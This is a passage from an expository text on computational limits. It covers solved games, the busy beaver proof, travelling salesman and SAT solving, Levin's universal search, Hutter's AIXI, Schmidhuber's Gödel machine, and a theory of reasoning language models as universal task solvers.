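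Researchers have also solved some relatives of chess. In losing chess, where captures are compulsory and a player wins by running out of pieces, Mark Watkins proved by computer that White wins by opening with a pawn to e3. Compulsory captures leave so few choices that the full 8 × 8 board is manageable. Mehdi Mhalla and Frédéric Prost weakly solved Gardner's minichess, played on a 5 × 5 board, and found it is a draw.

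### Case analysis in mathematics

Mathematicians also use computers to check cases, but they usually have to prove more themselves first. The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. There are infinitely many maps, so a computer can't try them all. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken found a set of fewer than 2,000 arrangements of countries and proved that every map must contain at least one of them. A computer then checked that none of these arrangements could appear in a smallest counterexample.

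The fifth busy beaver number is a more recent case. It concerns Turing machines, idealised computers that move along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a table of rules. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) defines the nth busy beaver number as the largest number of moves that a halting machine with n states and two symbols can make.

A machine with five states has ten rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each rule either halts the machine or specifies one of two symbols to write, one of two directions and one of five next states, which makes 21 options. There are therefore 21¹⁰ machines, or about 17 trillion. Running them all would not settle the question, because a machine that is still running after a billion steps might halt later.

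Most of the machines don't need to be checked separately, because changing a rule that a machine never uses makes no difference. A program can therefore leave each rule blank until the machine first uses it. It can also treat machines as identical if they differ only in the names of their states or in swapping left and right. This leaves about 181 million cases. General procedures, such as one that detects when a machine has begun to repeat itself, dealt with almost all of them.

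About 30 machines were still unresolved when Xu wrote. He proved that one of the two hardest, which had been on Georgi Georgiev's list of unsolved machines since 2003, never halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (bbchallenge Collaboration, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) credits individual people with settling this machine and a handful of other hard ones. The fifth Busy Beaver value is 47,176,870, and the proof-checking program Coq has verified it. General procedures settled nearly all the machines, but the last few needed separate proofs.

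### The physical ceiling

Hans-Joachim Bremermann, a mathematician and biophysicist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 1965 that the speed of light, thermodynamics and quantum mechanics limit every possible computer. Dividing the energy in the computer's mass, mc², by Planck's constant, h, gives the quantum limit of about 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram.

A computer with the mass of the Earth, 6 × 10²⁷ grams, could therefore process about 8 × 10⁷⁴ bits per second. Over the age of the universe, about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, it would have processed nearly 4 × 10⁹² bits. Shannon estimated that chess has 10¹²⁰ lines of play. Even at one bit per line, the computer would have finished less than one part in 10²⁷ of the work. Bremermann concluded that no computer will ever examine the whole game tree.

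Bremermann's limit is much less restrictive for a program that merges repeated positions. If each of the 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions took 10,000 bits of processing, one gram of computer running at the limit could label them all in about 35 seconds. Storage would be the larger problem. At 0.35 bits per position, as in the seven-piece tables, and one bit per carbon atom, the complete table would weigh about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, two-thirds as much as the Earth's atmosphere. Nobody knows how to build anything like this, but Bremermann's limit doesn't rule it out.

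A weak solution would need even less. The checkers proof covered about N^0.68 positions, where N is the number of possible positions, and the Othello proof about N^0.65. If chess followed the same pattern, a proof would cover between 10²⁹ and 10³¹ positions. At the speed of the Othello search, even the lower figure would take a million processor cores about 90 million years. Two games are weak evidence for such an estimate, and both have features that chess lacks. Checkers has compulsory captures, and every move in Othello fills a square. Takizawa suggests that chess might be the next great game to be weakly solved, but adds that this may take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster machines.

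The proof could also be much shorter. If White has a forced win, only the first half of the alpha-beta proof is needed, since no score is better than a win. The forced win might also be short, because Shannon's figure of 40 moves by each side describes a typical game between people rather than perfect play.

An argument can sometimes replace the search. Shannon considered a version of chess in which players may pass. Suppose Black could force a win in that game. White could pass on the first move, which would put Black in the position White had just been in, and then use Black's winning strategy with the colours swapped. The two sides can't both win, so Black has no such strategy, and White can get at least a draw. The argument fails for real chess because players have to move, and in some endgames having to move loses the game.

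## Why are many hard problems solved in practice?

No known program solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly, yet delivery companies plan routes and engineers check chip designs every day by solving large instances of such problems. This may be possible because the hardest instances are rare, or because an answer slightly worse than the best one is good enough. Researchers have studied two of these problems especially closely. In the travelling salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest tour through a list of cities. In SAT, short for satisfiability, the goal is to determine whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

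### The travelling salesman problem

George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson solved a 49-city travelling salesman problem in 1954, the first entry in the University of Waterloo's list of records. Even 28 cities have 27!/2, or about 5 × 10²⁷, possible tours, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 170 billion years. This explains the popular but mistaken belief, quoted in the University of Waterloo's *gaia2079471*, that the universe would end before anyone could route 28 cities.

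Record-setting programs compute a length that no tour can beat, then look for a tour that matches it, instead of listing all the tours. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* explains the method. The program gives each road a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the tour uses the road and 0 means that it doesn't. In any tour, the numbers on the roads at each city add up to 2, because the salesman arrives once and leaves once. A standard technique called linear programming quickly finds the numbers, including fractions, that satisfy this rule with the lowest total length. Every tour satisfies the rule, so no tour can be shorter than that total.

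Suppose there are two clusters of three towns, with 1 km between towns in the same cluster and 10 km between towns in different clusters. The lowest total is 6 km, from a separate loop around each cluster. This isn't a tour, so the program adds the rule that the roads leaving a cluster must add up to at least 2, which every tour obeys. The lowest total rises to 4 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 24 km. A tour of 24 km exists, so it must be the shortest, and the program doesn't have to compare the 60 possible tours.

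Larger problems need many extra rules. When more rules no longer help, the program picks a road and splits the tours into those that use it and those that don't, then computes a bound for each group. It discards any group whose bound is no better than the best tour found so far, much as alpha-beta pruning discards chess moves.

| Tour | Number of points | Proven result |
|---|---|---|
| Bars in South Korea | 81,998 | Shortest |
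| Chip-design problem from Bell Laboratories | 85,900 | Shortest |
| Stars | 109,399 | Shortest |
| Towns and other populated places worldwide | 1,904,711 | At most 0.0471% too long |
| Stars | 2,079,471 | At most 0.00074% too long |
| Stars | 1,331,906,450 | At most 0.38% too long |

The University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* dates the chip-design solution to 2005–06. The university's *hyg109399* reports that the 109,399-star tour took ten days on a network of processors. The same team also solved a set of 119,614 stars, but hesitates to count it because 10,215 of them form a separate outer rim.

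The number of cities is a poor guide to difficulty. The star team says that a tour of 49,687 British pubs was much harder than its tour of 109,399 stars, and the University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* lists a 33,708-city problem as still open. The pub tour took about 250 years of processor time and 557,271 subproblems. The Korean tour, solved in 2025, took about 44 years of processor time and only 2,121 subproblems, because the team spent much longer on each one. The team cautions that it may have been lucky with this example.

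The shortest known travelling salesman tour of the world's cities is 7,515,756 km long. Yuichi Nagata found it on 17 October 2025 and beat the previous record by 44 metres, according to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*. The lower bound, from 2007, is about 3,500 km less, so the tour can be shortened by at most that much.

Some algorithms are guaranteed in advance to find a solution within a fixed factor of the best one. Suppose a salesman must tour a set of cities, and going directly from one city to another is never longer than going through a third. The shortest network of roads that connects all the cities is no longer than the shortest tour, since removing one road from the tour leaves such a network. If the salesman follows the network and uses each road twice, he travels at most twice the length of the shortest tour, and skipping cities he has already visited doesn't make the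 trip longer. Nicos Christofides reduced the factor from 2 to 1.5 in 1976. One-way streets make the problem much harder, and Ola Svensson, Jakub Tarnawski and László Végh finally obtained a fixed factor for them in 2017. Nautilus' *One Way Salesman Finds Fast Path Home* describes their algorithm as finding short routes within groups of cities and patching them together.

### How a SAT solver learns from a conflict

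Suppose the host of a party has to choose guests under these rules:

1. If Ann and Bob both come, Cal comes.
2. If Bob comes, Dee comes.
3. Cal and Dee do not both come.
4. Bob or Eve comes.
5. If Ann comes without Bob, Eve stays away.
6. Pia or Quinn comes.

Each rule is a SAT clause, a list of conditions of which at least one must hold. For example, rule 2 is "Bob stays away or Dee comes".

A solver starts by guessing. Suppose it guesses that Ann comes, then Pia, then Quinn. None of these guesses forces anything else. It then guesses that Bob comes. Rule 1 now forces Cal to come, rule 2 forces Dee to come, and rule 3 is violated.

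The solver traces the conflict back to its causes. Cal came because of Ann and Bob, and Dee came because of Bob, so Pia and Quinn did not contribute to it. The solver adds rule 7, that Ann and Bob do not both come, and drops every guess after Ann. Rule 7 now keeps Bob away, so rule 4 requires Eve to come, but rule 5 requires her to stay away. This conflict depends only on Ann, so the solver adds rule 8, that Ann stays away. It soon finds a valid guest list, such as Eve and Pia.

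A program without learning would change its guess about Quinn and run into the same two conflicts again. With 20 unrelated guests between Ann and Bob, it could repeat them for each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations.

Most modern solvers use this method, called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) describes CDCL solvers as routinely handling formulas from hardware verification, software analysis and planning, often with millions of variables and clauses. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best program running on a single processor solved 327 of 400 formulas within 5,000 seconds each. The largest competition formula in *GraphBench* (2025), a collection of test problems, has 25.9 million variables, though its inclusion doesn't mean anyone has solved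 it.

### Why random formulas are hardest near 4.27 clauses per variable

In random 3-SAT, a program writes each clause by picking three variables at random and tossing a coin to decide whether each should be true or false. As the number of clauses per variable grows, formulas go from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. For large formulas, this change happens abruptly at about 4.27 clauses per variable. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026) notes that the hardest formulas are typically found around the point where half have a solution.

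A random formula with enough clauses almost certainly has no solution, because any fixed choice of values breaks each clause with probability 1/8. A formula with n variables and m clauses therefore has 2ⁿ·(7/8)ᵐ solutions on average, which shrinks towards zero once m is more than about 5.19n. Formulas go from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable earlier, at 4.27n, because a few formulas with enormous numbers of solutions pull the average up. With 200 variables and 854 clauses, the average is about 5 × 10¹⁰ solutions, although roughly half the formulas have none.

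Well below 4.27, there are so many solutions that a solver soon finds one. Well above it, a few guesses usually produce a conflict. Near 4.27, solutions are rare and conflicts appear only after many guesses. The best solvers fail on critically hard random formulas at much smaller sizes than on practical formulas, according to *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (2025).

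Random choices by the solver can help too. In 1999 Uwe Schöning analysed a program that starts from random values, picks any broken clause, and flips one of its three variables at random. At least one of the three differs from its value in any given solution, so each flip has at least a one in three chance of getting closer to that solution. If the program restarts after every 3n flips, it needs roughly (4/3)ⁿ attempts, even in the worst case. For 100 variables that is about 3 × 10¹² attempts, compared with 10³⁰ combinations for exhaustive search. The growth is still exponential, and most theorists believe that randomness alone can't make an intractable problem tractable.

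Settling for an approximate answer doesn't always help either. Assigning random values to the variables of a 3-SAT formula satisfies seven-eighths of its clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above seven-eighths is NP-hard, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once.

### Confining the cost to one small feature

Some problems can be solved in time that grows exponentially with only one feature of the input. Suppose 1,000 people are invited to a party, some pairs have quarrelled, and the host wants to remove at most 10 people so that no quarrelling pair remains. Trying every group of 10 means checking about 2.6 × 10²³ groups. But at least one person from each quarrelling pair must be removed, so a program can pick a remaining pair, try removing each person in turn, and repeat. After ten removals it has at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024,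 cases to check.

Suppose a host can remove at most k guests and wants no two of those remaining to have quarrelled. Finding whom to remove takes time roughly proportional to 2ᵏ times the number of quarrels. The problem is NP-complete when k can grow with the guest list, but for small k even a huge guest list is manageable. Parameterised complexity is the study of how features like k affect a problem's difficulty.

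For SAT, one such feature is treewidth, which measures how far the connections between variables are from forming a tree. If they form a chain or a tree, a program can work through the formula one part at a time and store only the information required for the next part. The running time is exponential in the treewidth but linear in the length of the formula.

### What researchers still can't explain

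The evidence doesn't support treewidth as an explanation for the success of SAT solvers, though it is a plausible one. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, tested formulas that ask whether a circuit can reach a faulty state in a given number of steps. Each formula contains one copy of the circuit per step, joined in a chain, so the treewidth stays bounded as the number of steps grows. For 766 circuits, they increased the number of steps up to 100 and fitted curves to the solving times, then repeated the test without clause learning.

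| Growth of solving time | Circuits, with learning | Circuits, without learning |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 333 | 169 |
| Polynomial, faster than linear | 268 | 272 |
| Exponential | 148 | 236 |
| Unclear | 17 | 89 |

Learning clearly helps, but treewidth does not determine how hard a circuit is. If it did, every circuit would be in the linear row. The ratio of clauses to variables and the tendency of variables to form clusters also did not separate the easy circuits from the hard ones.

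Zhang and colleagues favour another explanation, based on a structure they call a proofdoor. A proofdoor is a chain of summaries, each recording the information about the earlier parts of a formula that is needed to reason about the later parts. Singh and colleagues proved that formulas with short summaries have short proofs, and that an idealised solver, which always makes good guesses, finds those proofs quickly.

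The experiments only partly support this. With one way of computing the summaries, the solver had worked them out in order for 102 of the 133 linear circuits where the test finished, but for only 7 of the 18 exponential ones. With another, it had done so for 41 of 48 linear circuits and 3 of 4 exponential ones. Most tests on the exponential circuits ran out of time, so the evidence is weakest for the circuits that matter most to the comparison. The summaries grew exponentially in most of the exponential circuits that the researchers could measure.

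Other results are still puzzling. Shuffling the clauses, and occasionally swapping true and false for a variable, made the linear formulas take more than eight times as long on average, even though the logical problem was essentially the same. One circuit had exponential growth for odd numbers of steps and linear growth for even ones. Nobody can yet reliably predict whether a solver will finish on a new industrial formula.

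### Changing the problem

Describing a task differently can make it feasible to solve. *Compact SAT Encoding for Power Peak Minimization* (2025) reports on 33 extremely hard problems about scheduling factory work to limit peak power use. The solver finished none of them with an older translation into SAT. With a new translation it finished five, including one with 58 tasks and 27 workstations, in about 90 minutes. The new formula had 13 times as many variables as the old one but about a quarter fewer clauses.

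People can also change the surroundings to make a problem easier. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of warehouse robots, which may be worse than people at finding their way but don't need to be good at it if the floor has lines or barcode tags.

Protein folding shows how far a practical problem can differ from its formal version. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In a simplified model, the chain is a string of beads on a grid, and the task is to bring as many water-repelling beads as possible next to one another. Two groups proved in 1998 that this task is NP-hard. The writer Ramez Naam later cited protein folding as a problem with exponentially difficult cases when he argued against a sudden leap in machine intelligence.

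In 2020 the AI company DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold 2 in a blind test on proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers considered a score of about 90 comparable to laboratory measurements. The program had learned from roughly 170,000 known structures. It also compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives, because amino acids that touch in the folded shape tend to mutate together.

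The NP-hard problem covers every possible chain, and AlphaFold 2 didn't solve it. Living cells need proteins that fold quickly and reliably, so evolution has mostly removed the chains that don't. The program predicts a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it. It is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives and for the effects of single mutations. Some proteins have no fixed shape, and for those that switch between several, the program usually gives only one.

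### Short formulas that defeat standard solvers

A standard solver may be unable to solve a short formula even when the answer is obvious to a person. The best-known example is the problem of fitting 21 pigeons into 20 holes with no two sharing, which is clearly impossible. The formula needs only 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and 4,221 clauses.

The difficulty comes from how solvers learn. Every learned clause follows from earlier ones by resolution, which combines "A or X" and "B or not X" into "A or B". When a solver concludes that no solution exists, its learned clauses amount to a resolution proof. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof for the pigeon problem has a number of steps exponential in the number of holes, so a solver can't avoid them by guessing better.

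A program can avoid the barrier by detecting that the pigeons are interchangeable. It then adds clauses that put them in a fixed order, which rules out solutions that differ only in which pigeon is which. In tests in *satsuma* (2024), the solver CaDiCaL finished 3 of 10 pigeon formulas within ten minutes each. With the extra clauses, it finished all ten, in a tenth of a second on average. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that the winner of the main track at the 2026 SAT Competition combined the same symmetry tool with another solver.

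The extra clauses don't help where there is little symmetry. CaDiCaL solved 6 of 11 formulas derived from MD5, a function for scrambling data, both with and without the extra clauses. Most theorists also believe that no possible method of proof has short proofs for every formula without a solution.

### Ciphers and typical-case hardness

Cryptographers need hard instances that anyone can produce at will. Users pick their keys at random, so a cipher is useless if only a few keys are hard to find. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't show that secure ciphers exist, because NP-complete problems could still be easy in almost all cases.

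Designers therefore try to remove any structure that a solver could exploit. AES, a widely used cipher, scrambles a message in at least ten rounds, so that changing one bit of the key changes about half the bits of the output. A nearly correct guess at the key looks no better than a completely wrong one. A computer testing 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about 10¹³ years to try every 128-bit key, and the best published attack on the full cipher is only about four times faster.

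For some problems, typical instances are provably as hard as the worst. One example, which many encryption systems rely on, is finding x from the remainder of gˣ after division by a large prime p. Suppose a program could do this for 1 per cent of exponents. Given any other instance, an attacker could multiply the remainder by gʳ for a random r, which changes the exponent to x + r. It would take about 100 attempts, on average, to produce an instance the program can solve, and subtracting r would then give x. So for a given g and p, either almost every instance is hard or none is.

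Nobody has proved that these instances are hard, and a large enough quantum computer could solve them. Attackers usually have easier options. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists methods revealed by the Edward Snowden leaks, such as intercepting computers in the post, stealing keys and exploiting software bugs, and argues that mathematical difficulty is often among the least important factors in a system's security.

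## Can one program solve every problem almost as fast as a specialist?

The solvers in the last section are specialists. A travelling salesman program uses facts about tours, and a SAT solver uses facts about clauses. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a single program that solves any problem with a verifier and takes at most a constant factor longer than the best specialist. He published it in the same paper as his version of NP-completeness. The constant is usually enormous, and much of the later work is about reducing it or moving the overhead elsewhere.

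### Levin's universal search

Levin's method runs every possible program at the same time:

1. List all programs in some fixed language, written in binary so that no program is the beginning of another.
2. Give a program that is ℓ bits long a share of 2^(−ℓ) of the computer's time, so that each extra bit halves the share.
3. Whenever a program produces an output, pass it to the verifier. Stop as soon as the verifier accepts one.

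With halving shares, the condition in step 1 guarantees that the total never exceeds 1. Equal shares wouldn't work, because there are infinitely many programs. A program that gives a wrong answer wastes only the time needed to run and check it, and one that never stops can't use more than its share.

Suppose the language has only four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111, which get 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the computing time. Program 10 solves the problem in 20 steps, program 110 solves it in 5, and the other two never solve it. Program 110 finishes after 8 × 5 = 40 total steps, while program 10 would finish after 4 × 20 = 80, so the search ends after 40 steps.

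In general, let A be any program that solves the problem, ℓ(A) its description length, and T_A its running time, including the time to check its answer. A has had T_A steps once the whole search has taken 2^ℓ(A)·T_A, so the universal solver's time T_U satisfies

T_U ≤ 2^ℓ(A) · T_A.

This holds for every A that solves the problem, and nobody has to know which A is best. (Switching between programs adds some overhead, which the formula leaves out.)

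| Length of the specialist | Factor | Bound if the specialist takes one microsecond |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | about 1 millisecond |
| 30 bits | 1.1 × 10⁹ | about 18 minutes |
| 50 bits | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 36 years |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

A hundred bits is only about 12 characters of text, and most useful programs are far longer.

The factor depends on the specialist but not on the size of the instance. If a 100-bit specialist takes n² steps, the universal solver takes at most 2¹⁰⁰·n², which is still polynomial. If P = NP, then Levin's search already finds a solution to every solvable SAT formula in polynomial time, and a programmer could write it today without knowing which of the programs it runs finds the solutions. On a formula with no solution, it would run forever because the verifier would never accept an answer.

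The bound is consistent with the hardness of generalised chess. It is relative to the best specialist's running time, so if every specialist needs exponential time, the universal solver does too.

### Moving the cost into a search for proofs

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist then working in Switzerland, found a way to reduce the multiplying factor to 5. His paper *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) starts from any correct program for the problem, however slow, and looks for faster ones that provably give the same answers. It divides the computer's time among three processes:

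- The first gets 10 per cent of the time. It goes through all possible proofs, looking for ones that show that some program always agrees with the slow one and always finishes within a stated time limit.
- The second also gets 10 per cent. It works out what each of these time limits comes to for the instance at hand.
- The third gets 80 per cent. It runs the program with the lowest limit found so far for 1 step, then starts again and runs the best program for 2 steps, then 4, then 8, until one finishes.

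The 5 comes from the third process. If the best program needs t steps, the final run is less than 2t steps long, and all the runs together take less than 4t. At 80 per cent of the computer's time, that is 4t/0.8 = 5t. The full bound for an instance x is

T(x) ≤ 5·t_A(x) + d_A·s_A(x) + c_A,

where t_A(x) is the proven time limit for program A, s_A(x) is the time needed to calculate that limit, and d_A and c_A are constants that don't depend on x.

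The constant c_A covers the search for the proof and grows roughly as 2 to the power of the proof's length in bits. Suppose A is 100 bits long and the shortest proof about it is 1,000 bits. Hutter's algorithm may need around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to find the proof, while Levin's search needs 2¹⁰⁰·t. Hutter's algorithm is therefore faster only when t exceeds about 2⁹⁰⁰, or 10²⁷¹ steps, and no computer could solve instances that take that long.

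Needing no verifier gives the algorithm a practical-sounding advantage over Levin's. The proof guarantees that the answer is right. But the algorithm can't use a fast program whose correctness or running time nobody can prove.

### Problems with no fastest program

Some problems have no fastest specialist to compare with. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that, however large a speedup one chooses, there is a yes-or-no problem for which every program can be improved by that much. For example, there is a problem for which any program that takes T steps can be replaced by one that takes at most log₂ T steps on all but finitely many inputs. The new program can be replaced in the same way, without end.

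This is possible because the running times are enormous. One program might take 2^(2^(2^...)) steps, a tower of n twos, on an input of size n. The next takes a tower of n − 1 twos, and the one after that a tower of n − 2. Each speedup takes effect only at a larger input size than the last, and the programs tend to get longer because they have to store more answers for small inputs.

Blum's theorem is compatible with the two universal solvers because their speed guarantees have limits. Levin's search relies on a verifier, and checking a proposed yes or no answer to one of Blum's problems amounts to solving it. Any fixed verifier is therefore slower than some other program for the problem, and it slows the whole search. Hutter's algorithm is guaranteed to be nearly as fast only as programs that have a proof of correctness and a good enough proven time limit. Some of Blum's faster programs must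 lack one of these, since otherwise Hutter's algorithm would be both exponentially slower than one of them and at most about five times slower than that same program.

Blum's problems are artificial, but a milder effect occurs in ordinary mathematics. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd proved in 1982 that every method in a standard family for multiplying large matrices can be slightly improved.

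### AIXI: from solving problems to choosing actions

Levin's and Hutter's programs receive a problem and return an answer, but an agent also has to discover its situation. In 2000 Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that repeatedly takes an action and then receives an observation and a numerical reward.

AIXI builds on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Soatto, in *Intelligence isn’t about parameter count. It’s about time*, summarises the idea: run every program, then average the predictions of those that reproduce the data seen so far. Shorter programs count for more in the average, with a weight of 2^(−ℓ). AIXI treats each program q as a possible description of the world and discards those that conflict with its experience. It then considers every plan π, where a plan specifies what to do after every possible sequence of observations,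 and chooses the one that maximises

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(q, π),

where R(q, π) is the total reward the plan would earn if q were the true world. It takes the plan's first action, observes the result and repeats the calculation.

Suppose AIXI has one pull remaining, two levers to choose from, and only two world programs that fit its experience. In the first program, which is 10 bits long, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. In the second, which is 12 bits long, the left gives 0 and the right gives 3. The first program has four times the weight of the second, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The expected reward is 0.8 for the left lever and 0.6 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left.

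With two pulls, the agent can also learn from the first. If it starts on the left, it earns 2 in the first world. In the second world, it earns nothing on the first pull, but then knows to pull the right lever and earns 3. The average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2. Starting on the right averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.0, so starting on the left is still better.

No computer can run AIXI, even with unlimited time for each step. There are infinitely many programs to consider, and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce an output.

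Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to l bits long and allows each t steps per decision. Each program is a candidate agent rather than a description of the world, and it outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. Before the first decision, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their reward. At each decision, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

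There are about 2^l candidates, so a decision takes about t·2^l steps. If the candidates are up to 60 bits long and each runs for a millisecond, one decision takes about 37 million years. Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as good, judged by these estimates, as any agent within the same length and time limits that has a sufficiently short proof that its estimates are not too high.

### The Gödel machine

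AIXItl repeats the same enormous search for every decision. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which could replace its own search method with a better one. It starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. The axioms used in these proofs describe the machine's hardware, its code, the available information about its environment and the goal used to measure its success.

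The machine rewrites its code when it finds a proof that switching to the new version would lead to a higher expected score than continuing to look for something better. Because the proof has to cover both options, the machine doesn't accept a small improvement that would get in the way of a larger one it could expect to find. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher.

There is no useful limit on how long the first proof will take to find. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some true statements have no proof from the machine's axioms, so the machine may have to ignore changes that would help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement for proof. Their system changes its own code and tests the new versions on programming tasks. Testing instead of proving makes the system possible to run but gives up Schmidhuber's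 guarantee.

### Is AIXItl just brute force?

Some enthusiasts for Hutter's theory say that AIXItl is provably smarter than a human brain at general problem solving. Critics reply that AIXItl is merely brute force, so the theorem means only that no method beats brute force on general problems. They think this is true only if "general" means that the problems have no structure at all. Real problems have plenty of structure, and an agent built to exploit it would do better. Defenders answer that AIXItl learns from what it observes, and that it is brute force only in the sense that all search is.

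The critics are right that AIXItl chooses its actions by exhaustive search, since it runs through about 2^l programs for every decision. But the programs it searches are agents, and some of these may plan cleverly or learn quickly. The theory also assumes that problems have some structure, because AIXI's weights strongly favour worlds with short descriptions. The no-free-lunch theorems instead count every possible problem equally.

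The more serious problem is that the theorem allows AIXItl far more computation than its rivals. Each rival gets t steps per decision, while AIXItl, which considers programs up to l bits long, uses t·2^l. Suppose AIXItl and a specialist each get 10¹⁵ steps per decision. The specialist can use all of them, but if AIXItl considers programs up to 40 bits long, it can run each one for only about 900 steps. The theorem then guarantees only that AIXItl will match programs of up to five characters that run for up to about 900 steps per decision. The guarantee doesn't cover programs that exceed either limit, and any agent comparable to a human brain would surely exceed both.

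Hutter himself has weakened the case for AIXI. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), he and Jan Leike showed that its behaviour can depend heavily on the programming language used to measure length. In a badly chosen language, the shortest description that fits the agent's experience might describe a world that punishes the agent forever if it does anything other than sit still. AIXI would then sit still and never find out that the belief was false. One sense in which AIXI was claimed to be optimal is that no other agent does at least as well in every computable world and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that this is true of every agent. They still thought AIXI might serve as a standard for AI, but only relative to a choice of language.

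Researchers have built small approximations. One, described by Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues in 2011, learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without being told the rules. It became practical by giving up most of its generality. It considered a limited family of world models instead of all programs, and sampled possible futures instead of listing them.

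### Learning as a way to shorten programs

The factor 2^ℓ(A) depends on the language in which the program is written, because the program's length does. In 1984 Solomonoff pointed out that a solver could use experience to change the language, giving short names to pieces of program that had been useful before. The 100-bit specialist in the table above might consist of a 40-bit routine used twice, plus another 20 bits. If earlier tasks had led the solver to give the routine a 5-bit name, the specialist would shrink to 5 + 5 + 20 = 30 bits, and the bound would fall from 4 × 10¹⁶ years to 18 minutes.

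Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, develop this idea into a theory of language models that reason. A language model writes text one piece (a token) at a time, picking each at random according to probabilities it has learned. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Achille and Soatto treat each chain as one attempt at a solution and assume that a verifier can check the result, which is possible for a program with a set of tests or a mathematical proof in a formal language. They call this setting "admittedly narrow", since in most real problems the solver also has to learn what counts as a good answer.

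They first need a fair measure of time for a solver that guesses. Finding a 20-bit password by trying every possibility takes up to 2²⁰ steps, or about a million. A program that guesses the first ten bits and tries every combination of the others takes only 1,024 steps, but it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of succeeding. They therefore divide the number of steps in a successful run by the probability of that run, which gives 2²⁰ for both programs. They call the lowest such ratio the proper time, τ.

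A deterministic program can find the solution after extending at most about τ partial runs if it always extends the run with the lowest ratio of length to probability. When it reaches the solution, no partial run is longer than τ times its own probability. The probabilities of separate runs add up to at most 1, so their lengths add up to at most τ.

Letting a model run until it succeeds can take much longer than stopping and restarting it. Suppose a model finds the answer in 10 steps 99 per cent of the time and otherwise runs for ever. Its average time is infinite. If the user stops and restarts every unsuccessful attempt after 10 steps, the average is 10/0.99, or about 10.1 steps. Achille and Soatto (2026) add, in the revised version of *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* published in the journal *Entropy*, that this requires attempts that can be restarted or undone. That is easy when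 an agent is testing code in isolation, but not when its actions have permanent effects.

With this measure, Levin's bound also holds for solvers that choose programs at random. If the solver picks program A with probability m(A), its proper time is at most C·τ_A/m(A), where C is the slowdown factor from simulating one program inside another. Setting m(A) to 2^(−ℓ(A)) gives Levin's factor again, and training can lower the bound by raising m(A) for the programs that will solve future tasks.

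### How past data becomes speed

The central theorem concerns a successful run h and past data D. If the model gives h a probability of p before training and p′ afterwards, the time needed to find it falls by a factor of p′/p. The logarithm of a probability, with the sign reversed, is also the number of bits needed to encode h using the model. So if ℓ(h) is the length of that code before training and ℓ(h | D) the length afterwards,

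log₂(speed-up) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h | D) = I(h : D).

I(h : D) is the information the data and the solution share. Each bit halves the search time. A hint works the same way, so ten useful bits in a user's instructions would reduce an hour's search to about 3.5 seconds.

Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the theorem follows from their definition of proper time by simple algebra. For an actual model, "shared information" just means how much more likely training has made the solution, so the theorem can't be used to predict which data will help. The theorem also allows training to hurt, since a model takes longer to find the right approach if training lowers the probability it gives that approach. An ideal version of the theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. This makes the shared information independent of any one model, but no program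 can calculate it in general.

Learning within Levin's search is older than language models. Achille and Soatto note that in 1997 Schmidhuber, Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering used an adaptive version that drew on solutions to earlier tasks.

Learning can also reduce the number of steps a solver takes. A solver that has learned a standard procedure for analysing signals still needs hundreds of steps each time it uses the procedure. If it has a tool that does the whole calculation, or has stored the procedure in its weights, it needs only one step. However, this requires more memory and gives the solver more tools to choose from.

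### Why a simple world would leave little to learn

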